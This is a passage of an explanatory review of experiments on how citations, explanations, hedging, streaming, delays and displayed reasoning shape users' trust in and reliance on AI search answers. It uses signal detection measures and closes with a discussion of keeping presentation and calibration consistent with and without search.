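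Users can agree with an AI model without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the user's first answer already matches the AI's advice. One solution is to collect a first answer before showing the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians and a system that answers dermatology questions with citations. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and the first answers showed that physicians had corrected 110 mistakes but given up a right answer in 23 cases.

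But asking for a first answer may make people reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that, in ten datasets, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time. Asking for a first answer is also unlike ordinary use, where people ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer. Having a separate group answer the same questions without help would show how many people would have given each answer anyway, without affecting the main participants.

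A researcher also has to decide whether each participant sees one presentation style or both. Showing both requires fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison, but the contrast draws attention to the cue being tested. For example, someone who has just seen an answer with three links will notice when the next one has none. Showing each participant only one style is more realistic, because a product's users may see only one for weeks.

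Most tests make half the answers wrong, which lets them measure agreement with right answers and with wrong answers equally precisely. Search products are usually more accurate than that, and people might check less if they noticed that most answers were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave each participant three right answers and one wrong one. A much higher share of right answers would require many more participants or questions, because if 95 percent of answers were right, a participant with eight questions would usually see no wrong answer.

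Participants also need a reason to judge carefully. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) paid participants a base fee of $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so that they wouldn't just accept or reject everything.

The researcher should register the analysis before collecting data, including the sample size and the rules for excluding people. The key comparison is the interaction, which tests whether the manner changes agreement by a different amount for right answers than for wrong ones. Registering it keeps a chance result in some other comparison from being reported as the main finding.

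### A worked case with 308 people

Kim and colleagues ran the clearest experiment of this kind in August 2024, after preregistering their design and analysis. They recruited 320 American adults online and kept 308 after exclusions. Each person answered eight yes/no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once.

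The questions had to be ones that people couldn't answer from memory. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 based on two books of odd facts for children, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One asks whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (The answer is no; it is about half.)

ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and another for the wrong one, each a single paragraph of at most 180 words. Perplexity supplied the sources in response to the same prompts. All the sources were real and relevant, and they were usually accurate even when the answer was wrong. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves, and they did not learn during the test whether an answer was right.

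| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when right (1–7) | Confidence when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations alone raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by almost 5 when it was wrong. Sources alone raised it by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. People also spent longer on wrong answers with sources (1.39 minutes, versus 0.89 without), perhaps because some found that a source contradicted Theta.

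Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2 percent if they hadn't. People chose when to click, so the difference may partly reflect who clicked and on which questions.

### Discrimination and the tendency to agree

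Pairs of percentages are hard to compare when both change at once. *Signal detection theory* converts each pair into two measures, one for how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and one for how readily they agree with either. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people spotting inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues used it to study how people take AI advice.

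The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader an impression of how plausible it is. These impressions follow one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The reader agrees whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. *Discrimination*, written *d'*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The tendency to agree, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative when the reader agrees easily and positive when the reader is hard to convince.

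Let *H* be the share of right answers that people agree with (the hit rate) and *F* the share of wrong ones (the false alarm rate). Then

*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In spreadsheets, this function is called NORM.S.INV. For answers with neither explanation nor sources, z(0.672) = 0.445 and z(0.782) = 0.779, so *d'* = 0.445 − 0.779 = −0.33 and *c* = −½ × (0.445 + 0.779) = −0.61.

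| Shown with Theta's answer | Discrimination (*d'*) | Tendency to agree (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation only | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources only | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people agree more. They moved *c* by 0.25, about three times its standard error, while the change in *d'* was only about one standard error. Sources did the reverse, raising *d'* by 0.49, or about three standard errors, and hardly changing *c*. With both, people kept most of the gain in discrimination but also agreed more often. (These standard errors treat all answers as independent, which is only roughly true.)

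Even with sources, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their *d'* was only 0.15, where 0 means that people agree with right and wrong answers equally often. They still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Counting correct final answers would have made the results harder to interpret. A user who agrees with Theta when it is wrong is also wrong, so anything that raises agreement equally for right and wrong answers will raise users' accuracy when Theta is right and lower it when Theta is wrong. Kim and colleagues found such an interaction between explanations and Theta's correctness when they analyzed accuracy, but that alone isn't evidence that explanations affected how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

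Berger and colleagues show that users do better by agreeing more with an AI that is more accurate than they are. In the Theta experiment, where half the AI's answers were wrong, 52.6 percent of people's final answers were correct with sources only, compared with 47.7 percent with explanations only. If the agreement rates stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct answers than sources once Theta was right more than about 75 percent of the time. A developer with a very accurate model might reasonably accept a more negative *c*, unless a wrong answer could do serious harm.

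### What the pooled rates leave out

The calculation above pools everyone's answers because each person saw each version only once. One person's hit rate for a version could therefore only be 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both values. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of answers. Someone who agreed with four right answers out of four would get 4.5/5, or 0.9. Someone who agreed with one out of one would get 1.5/2, or 0.75, but we can't learn much about a person from one answer.

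Pooling also distorts *d'* when people have different thresholds. Two people could both have a *d'* of 1 while one is very trusting (*c* = −1) and the other very skeptical (*c* = 1). The trusting person would agree with 93 percent of right answers and 69 percent of wrong ones, and the skeptic with 31 and 7 percent. Their pooled rates, 62 and 38 percent, give a *d'* of only 0.62. A cue that brought people's thresholds closer together could therefore raise the pooled *d'* without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

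A regression that gives each person and each question its own baseline avoids most of this problem. Kim and colleagues fitted one and confirmed that sources changed agreement differently for right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.002). A new study could use the probit version of this regression, in which the effect of correctness is an estimate of *d'*. The study would also need more data to detect smaller effects. At similar agreement rates, an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.3 in *d'* requires about 650 answers for each rate, roughly twice as many as in the Theta experiment.

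The choice of questions is a more serious limit. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong. This result can't be generalized to chatbot users, because the researchers had kept only questions that most people in the pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already thought. Participants also started with an unusual number of false beliefs that sources could correct, so sources could help less on everyday questions.

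*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a very different baseline. Its 192 participants saw four right and four wrong answers to difficult medical questions, with the same text in every condition, and could open links and search the web. Without any display of uncertainty, participants agreed with 82.7 percent of right answers and 51.7 percent of wrong ones, a *d'* of 0.90. This *d'* can't be compared with Theta's because the questions and search rules differed, so a cue's effect can only be judged by changes within an experiment.

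One of the displays shaded each word according to how unsure the model had been about it. Agreement rose to 88.6 percent for right answers and 57.3 percent for wrong ones. Discrimination barely changed, at 1.02, while *c* went from −0.49 to −0.69, so a warning about uncertainty can apparently make people more inclined to agree.

The same arithmetic can change how a published result should be interpreted. Palod and colleagues gave difficult math and science problems to people who mostly couldn't solve them, with 25 people in each condition. They concluded that reasoning traces (the text a model generates before its answer) and one-sided explanations were "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against the answer helped people judge it better.

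| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The rates don't support that contrast. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so discrimination improved as much as it did with arguments on both sides. The two conditions differ in *c*, because traces also made people more willing to accept answers. But with about 100 judgments per rate, the largest gain in *d'* is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the experiment can't establish that any of the three improved discrimination.

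### Mistakes that spoil the test

Real answers from search mode and closed-book mode usually differ in their facts as well as their manner, so showing them to people usually can't isolate the effect of presentation. Even careful experiments can change the content along with the manner. Theta's explanations added claims, and three of the 12 written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave population figures that worked out to about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reused the task with 604 people and added right answers with inconsistent explanations.

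A test can also make a product look better than it is by using better sources than the product does. Anyone who opened one of Theta's sources had a good chance of finding the truth. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, by contrast, fewer than a third of the citations from GPT-5's ordinary search supported their statements. Physicians in the dermatology study judged 60.6 percent of individual sources to support the system's answer. When physicians started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the system, and in 2 of 25 if none did. The physicians' own judgments defined these groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, but it suggests that opening a source protects people much less when the page appears to support the mistake.

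The links in a user test should come from a random sample of the product's own answers, including any that are broken or lead to irrelevant or inaccurate pages. Some experiments have used deliberately false or random citations. These are useful for studying the effect of merely having a link, but they are no more typical of a product than perfect citations.

If a user test includes only correct answers, every increase in agreement looks like an improvement. If Theta had always been right, explanations would have seemed better than sources, because they raised agreement by 11 points, while sources raised it by 6. The harm from explanations and the main benefit of sources appeared only when Theta was wrong.

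A test that relies on self-report can even get the direction of an effect wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement by 10 points, yet people's confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of Theta's justification rose from 2.81 to 3.90.

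## What citations, wording and signs of searching do to users' trust

Unlike the Theta experiment, most studies of citations recorded only ratings or preferences, not whether people adopted the answer. They suggest that citations make answers more appealing, but their evidence on whether bad citations do this as well as good ones is weaker than their abstracts imply.

### One citation, five citations and random ones

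In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the study's website cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, others one per answer, and others five. The website, not ChatGPT, found these citations by running a Google search on the finished answer. For some participants, it then swapped them for pages found for other people's questions, so the citations could be unrelated to the answer.

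Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one averaged 8.10, and those with five averaged 8.17. Having any citation added about 0.4 points, a small effect (0.17 standard deviations). The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but they never directly compared all the answers with random citations to the answers with none. In their regression, having a citation raised ratings by 0.39 points, and random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Combining that gap with the group averages gives answers with random citations a rating of about 7.99, which is 0.26 points above answers without any.

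The 0.26 effect of random citations may be due to chance. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent, though some people rate everything generously. If correcting for this doubled the standard errors, the overall effect of citations would still be barely significant, but the effect of random citations wouldn't be.

The only direct test covers answers whose random citations participants had checked by hovering the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. These answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent.

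This low rate also casts doubt on the gap between valid and random citations. Both kinds appeared as plain numbers, so people who didn't hover couldn't tell them apart. If people checked about a tenth of the answers with random citations, low ratings of the checked answers would explain less than 0.1 points of the 0.27-point gap. The rest is probably a chance difference between the groups. If chance can produce a gap that large, the 0.4-point main effect is less certain too. Answers with citations also arrived slightly later because of the extra search, and the delay could have affected the ratings.

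Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. With five citations, 59 of 101 participants checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 with a single citation. More links may encourage checking, or five citation numbers may just be easier to hover over by accident.

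### Valid links, bad links and the AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Only the presentation of the answers differed between groups. People rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

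| Change in presentation | Effect on trust (points out of 7) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Links added | +0.091 | 0.03 |
| One valid link replaced with a bad one | −0.021 | 0.41 |
| Same text labeled as ordinary search, not AI | +0.043 | 0.27 |
| Color highlighting for certainty | −0.157 | under 0.01 |

The p-values come from a robustness check in which Li and Aral shuffled the group labels 500 times and counted how often chance produced an effect that large. This test is stricter than their main analysis, which treats one person's nine ratings as independent. The effect of links passed this test but was tiny, at less than a tenth of a point.

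The abstract states that links and citations increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". But Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, so they didn't test answers in which every citation was bad. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the bad link runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so one bad link could have canceled anywhere from none to roughly half of the benefit of having links. Most of the bad links were broken. Only two answers had a working link to an irrelevant page, and the estimate for those is too imprecise to be useful.

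People also had little chance to notice the bad links. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers, so even if every extra click was on a link, most links went unopened. The extra time shrank after the first three answers, so people who use a product every day may check even less.

Two of the nine answers were wrong, which Li and Aral had not planned. When asked how government policy could fight inflation, Google's AI recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title pointed to the mistake. The other wrong answer, about vaccines for adults, recommended a booster for a much narrower age range than the cited article did, and links had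 no significant effect on trust in it. Links had a significant effect on only three of the nine topics, including inflation, and with that many topics, one or two of those results could be chance. The inflation answer is still the closest the experiment comes to showing that citations increase trust in a wrong answer.

Li and Aral also conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search. Their robustness check doesn't support this, since a difference as large as theirs came up by chance 27 percent of the time. People were more willing to share the answer with a friend when they thought it came from traditional search (0.14 points, p = 0.02), but that version also used a different Google layout, so the label may not be the only cause.

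### Citations in preference votes

Users of Search Arena vote between two answers from unnamed search models, with the links visible. Miroyan and colleagues analyzed about 12,000 of these votes to find out which features the winning answers had. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other. They then added the gap in a feature such as the number of citations:

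log odds that answer A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (A's feature − B's feature).

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If β is positive, the answer with more of the feature tends to win when the two models are equally strong. Miroyan and colleagues normalized the feature gaps. The last column of the table shows how often an answer would win if it had one unit more of the feature than an answer from an equally strong model.

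| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

The last two rows have attracted the most attention because they suggest users like irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. They are based on about 800 conversations, not the full set of votes, and a language model judged whether each page supported its claim. The "irrelevant" group includes links to pages on related topics and links for claims that go slightly beyond their source, so some may have been useful to the person who asked. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

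The analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, because nobody added or removed citations at random. An answer with more citations usually makes more claims and may have more useful facts, and either could be why users vote for it. Length is the most obvious alternative explanation, and the published citation coefficients don't appear to be adjusted for it. An answer with 30 cited claims will tend to have more irrelevant citations than one with five, so if users just like long answers, they will appear to like irrelevant citations.

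Users also seem to favor some kinds of links over others. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often (β = −0.071), while those citing social media or technical sites won slightly more often. Users may have judged the sources by name, or Wikipedia may have been a poor match for questions about recent events. A proper test would show people the same answer with and without its irrelevant citations.

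### Why sources reduced overreliance in one experiment

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how users scrutinize chatbot answers, notes that sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they only weakly support the answer. The studies behind these findings differ in several ways that could explain the apparent conflict.

| | What people gave | Questions | Sources | How much people checked |
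|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trust rating | Their own | Search results or random pages | Hovered on 9.8% of cited answers |
| Li and Aral | Trust rating | Nine on public issues | Google's links, some with one bad | About one extra click per three answers |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Vote between two answers | Their own | The models' own citations | Not reported |
| Kim and colleagues | Final answer to a question | Set questions with two options | Real, relevant and usually accurate | Opened a source for about 26% of cited answers |

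The studies differ most in what they measured. Kim and colleagues recorded both people's ratings and their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how much the response helped them decide from 2.91 to 4.59 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 47 percent. But people agreed with the wrong answer 10 percentage points less often. The ratings alone would have looked much like the results of Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral.

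Users can reasonably give a wrong answer a high rating if it includes a helpful link that shows the answer is wrong. In their comments, 45 participants mentioned going against Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Users reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. The test had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a fairly large change in reliance.

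Links probably protect people from mistakes only when the sources are good. Theta's sources were usually accurate, so opening one could correct a mistake. Opening a random page wouldn't help, and a page that repeats the mistake could make things worse, as the dermatology experiment suggested.

Checking the sources also helps, but it doesn't seem to account for the whole benefit. When Theta was wrong and offered no sources, people reached the right answer 19.5 percent of the time, averaged over responses with and without explanations. With sources, this rose to 24.2 percent when people didn't open any and 37.0 percent when they did. People opened a source in only a quarter of the cases where Theta was wrong and offered them, but those cases account for slightly more than half the improvement, assuming people would otherwise have done equally well whether or not they opened one. That assumption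 is shaky because people chose when to look.

Kim and colleagues' participants may have checked more because they had to commit to an answer. They also weren't allowed to search the web themselves, so Theta's links were their only way to check. Someone who only has to move a trust slider has less reason to open a page. Money doesn't explain the difference, since participants received a flat $3.75 with no bonus for being right. People's existing knowledge probably matters too. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of how explanations affect trust in answers based on retrieved text, some participants overlooked the explanations when they felt confident about the topic.

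The evidence therefore suggests that citations usually make an answer more appealing, and that they reduce overreliance when people open them and find correct information. Both effects can happen together. The reduction in overreliance is less certain in real products, where cited pages often fail to support the claims next to them. None of these experiments varied both whether the answer was right and whether its sources were good while recording what people finally believed, so it is unclear whether bad citations increase overreliance or just fail to reduce it.

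### Hedges and highlighting

The most relevant experiment on hedging dates from 2024, when Kim and a partly different group of colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Participants rarely clicked the source links, as Kim and colleagues later noted, so they may have judged the answers mostly by their wording. Hedges can also put people off right answers, so the gain in accuracy isn't a reason to hedge everything.

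This experiment's age matters less than it would for a test of model accuracy, because it concerns how people react to a sentence. It also suggests that counting hedges could underestimate the effect of search mode. If an answer changes from "I think it opened in 1932" to "Sources suggest it opened in 1932", the number of hedges may stay the same, but the answer may lose the kind of hedge readers respond to most. Nobody seems to have tested that exact change.

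In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust more than links raised it. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange. According to the abstract, the highlighting reduced trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but no group saw only green, so the experiment can't show that a sign of high confidence reduces trust.

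Orange highlighting seems to have caused most of the drop in trust. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colors. If about half the highlighted answers had only orange, the overall drop of 0.16 would mean that people trusted answers with both colors about as much as plain text. People would then have been reacting sensibly to a warning rather than to color itself.

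Li and Aral didn't test whether the warning helped people reject false statements. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people agreed slightly more often with both right and wrong answers when uncertain words were shaded. The colors meant different things in the two studies, so the results don't directly conflict. But a developer can't assume that lower trust ratings will lead to less reliance.

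### Length

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the answer was no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model actually was, people got better at judging whether its answers were right.

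Search mode may also affect trust by making answers longer. GPT-4o-mini's answers were 61 percent longer with search on, and readers who take length as a sign of knowledge might trust them more even without the links. But the extra text in a search answer may be useful background, while the longer explanations in an experiment may just repeat the point. A researcher could separate the effect of length from that of added information by adding sentences that contain no new facts and seeing whether people agree more often.

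In the Search Arena votes, the association between length and winning was less than half as strong for factual lookups as for all requests. Factual lookups are also the questions on which users preferred Gemini with search to Gemini without it, so length seems unlikely to be the main reason. Length could matter more for requests for analysis, where answers are longer and users have no single fact to check.

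### Streaming and waiting

Search mode usually takes longer than closed-book mode, and the product often shows a message such as "Searching the web" during the wait. The answer then streams, appearing word by word. The delay, message and streaming are easy to overlook in a test because they don't appear in a saved answer or a screenshot.

The way an answer appears on screen can strongly affect whether users prefer it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from compar:IA, a French government website where people vote between two unnamed models. When someone entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random between streaming a new answer and showing a stored one all at once. Many stored texts had also appeared as streamed answers, so Chen and colleagues could compare votes on identical wording. Across 265 texts, the same answer won 57 percent of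 its decisive votes when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once.

Voters also more often described the instant version as incomplete, superficial or incorrect, although both versions had the same words. So people can give reasons about an answer's content when something else caused their preference. If a researcher streamed the search answers but showed the closed-book answers all at once, that difference could easily outweigh the effect of citations.

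Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see streaming as a sign of work, or may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations. People compared the answers side by side, which probably made the instant one look odd, so the effect could be smaller for someone who sees one answer at a time.

Chen and colleagues used delays caused by busy servers to test the effect of extra waiting, and detected no benefit for slower answers once both answers were streaming. They could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling made users 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

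Most of the delay in search mode comes before the answer starts, and a laboratory experiment found some benefit from a pause at that point. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o and delayed the first word by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the responses as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and as less useful after 2 seconds than after 9.

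The delay had no significant effect on trustworthiness, but with about 80 people for each waiting time, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points. Usefulness was one of seven ratings, and its p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while others blamed a poor connection or another technical problem. None of the tasks was a simple factual question, where a 20-second pause might look more like a fault than careful work.

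### "Searching" messages and source counts

There is very little evidence on how search status messages affect trust. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that keeps a chatbot's answer and delay the same and changes only whether users see "Searching the web" or "Read 24 sources". The closest result for an AI system, cited by Tan and colleagues, is that showing "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust and made the system seem more transparent.

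Older research on websites suggests that search messages could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues describe a 2011 paper by Buell and Norton, who ran experiments with simulated travel and dating sites. People valued a service more when it showed its work while they waited than when it gave them identical results immediately. Buell and Norton called this the labor illusion. The number of sites searched made no difference to how much people valued the service.

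This matches Ding and colleagues' finding that five citations did no better than one. Both results suggest that whether an answer shows signs of research matters more than how much research it shows, so a count of 24 sources might add little to a message that already mentions searching. In the Search Arena votes, by contrast, answers with more citations won more often, but this result is confounded with answer length. Users also can't open a source count to check anything, as they can with a row of links.

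The missing experiment would show people the same stored answers, half of them wrong, after the same delay. While waiting, one group would see a blank screen, another a search message, and a third the same message with a source count. Each group's display would be the same for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't help anyone tell them apart. Any increase in agreement with the answers would come from the display alone.

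### Displayed reasoning

Some products also show a model's reasoning trace, usually as a summary. Palod and colleagues tested summaries as well as full traces. With summaries, people accepted 66.0 percent of right answers and 51.0 percent of wrong ones, compared with 60.4 and 54.2 percent when they saw only the answer. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether summaries help, hurt or have no effect.

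Participants' opinions of the reasoning closely tracked their opinions of the answer. They judged the answer correct 86.7 percent of the time when they found a full trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, and 35.6 percent of the time when they didn't. Half the answers were actually correct. A convincing trace may have persuaded people, or people who already believed the answer may have liked the trace more.

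Participants were also poor at recognizing which text came from the process that produced the answer. They found the full traces helpful for understanding that process in 56.5 percent of cases, and one-sided explanations helpful in 83.0 percent, although a different model had written those explanations after the answer was finished.

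## Deciding whether presentation should stay the same with and without search

A developer worried about these effects could make answers look and sound the same with and without search. Whether this would help users depends on what "the same" means.

### Two meanings of "the same"

*Constant manner* means that answers have the same wording, hedging and layout with and without search. *Constant calibration* means that answers expressing the same confidence are equally likely to be right in both modes. For example, if 60 percent of answers that begin "I think" are right without search, 60 percent of answers that begin that way should be right with search.

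The two conflict when search improves accuracy on some questions but not others. Suppose half of a product's questions are about recent facts and half are logic puzzles. Search raises accuracy on recent facts from 60 to 90 percent, but accuracy on puzzles is 70 percent either way. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how sure the answers sound and how often they are right. All the numbers are invented.

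| How sure the answers sound | Recent facts, closed-book | Recent facts, search | Puzzles, closed-book | Puzzles, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on facts and 70% on puzzles in both modes | 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% on facts and 70% on puzzles in both modes | +30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% in closed-book mode and 80% in search mode | +5 | −10 | −5 | +10 |
| As sure as they are accurate, for each kind of question in each mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

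In the top two rows, the model's manner stays the same with and without search, and both rows are 30 points off on recent facts in one of the modes. The row with 65 and 80 percent is like a product that uses a single tone for all its search answers. Its average assurance matches its average accuracy in each mode, so a developer who checked only the averages would miss that it sounds too sure about puzzles whenever it searches. To stay calibrated in both modes, the model has to sound surer about recent facts when it has search, but no surer about puzzles.

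How accurate do answers have to be before a model should drop its hedges? In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't attach numbers to this ranking, but a developer could. Let *c* be what a hedge costs the reader of a right answer, and *s* what it saves the reader of a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability *p*, dropping the hedge gains *p* × *c* on average and loses (1 − *p*) × *s*. It is worth dropping when

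*p* > *s* / (*c* + *s*).

If hedging a wrong answer does four times as much good as hedging a right answer does harm, the threshold is 80 percent. In the example, the model should then stop hedging about recent facts when it has search, but keep hedging about puzzles. For a drug dose, the ratio might be 19 to 1, which puts the threshold at 95 percent, so an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right should keep its hedge even after a search. In the formula, searching matters only if it changes *p*.

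### Reasons to keep the manner constant

If the tone stays the same with and without search, readers can't mistake a change of tone for a gain in accuracy. This protection is easy to provide because the developer doesn't have to know how accurate the model is on each kind of question.

But a constant manner only stops search from adding authority, and doesn't reduce the authority that closed-book answers already have. The small Qwen model that Xuan and colleagues tested, for example, was highly confident in its wrong answers even without search. Using the same manner with search would carry over that overconfidence. The argument for a constant manner is strongest when closed-book answers are already fairly well calibrated and search doesn't make them much more accurate.

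Keeping the presentation the same would also make it fairer to compare answers with and without search, because people choosing between them may be judging the tone or the links instead of the facts. A developer can address this in the evaluation, by stripping the links from test answers or rewriting both answers in one style, and still give users whatever presentation serves them best.

Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations when they compared Gemini with and without search, so their result can't show whether citations are useful in a product. A vote with visible links is closer to real use, but winning it doesn't show that an answer's facts are better. Even with the links hidden, a phrase like "According to the ministry's timetable" reveals which answer used search, and a sentence like "The full list is here" looks broken. Someone choosing between models may want to test with links both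 hidden and visible, but choosing a presentation requires testing what users will see.

The remaining argument is for a consistent character. Many products let the model decide when to search, so one reply in a conversation may draw on web pages and the next may not. If the model is warm and tentative in one reply and clipped and certain in the next, users may feel they are dealing with two different assistants. They also can't learn how much doubt its hedges indicate.

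*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about unstable characters in general. The researchers studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity when it played other characters, such as a ghost or a bard, with its activity when it answered normally, and found a direction that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant persona. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move models away from that persona. The researchers conclude that training ties models to the persona only loosely.

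However, coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their default persona, and most searches are probably more like these than like an emotional conversation. Lu and colleagues measured how far a model had moved toward playing someone else, not how formal or certain it sounded. A doctor can write a referral letter in one register and talk to a patient in another without seeming like a different person. Above all, users need to recognize how much doubt "I think" expresses from one reply to the next, so the model's calibration should stay constant, though its wording can change.

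### Reasons to let it change

Answers written without search usually have no working links, so making the two modes look identical would mean hiding the links in search mode. Readers would then lose the quickest way to check an answer.

Few people use it, though. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. They also clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when a summary appeared. Low use doesn't make links worthless, since most searches may not be worth checking, and sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones in the Theta experiment. But a developer can't excuse an overconfident answer by pointing to its links if nearly everyone will read only the answer. The argument also supports only the links, not a change in the hedging or the layout.

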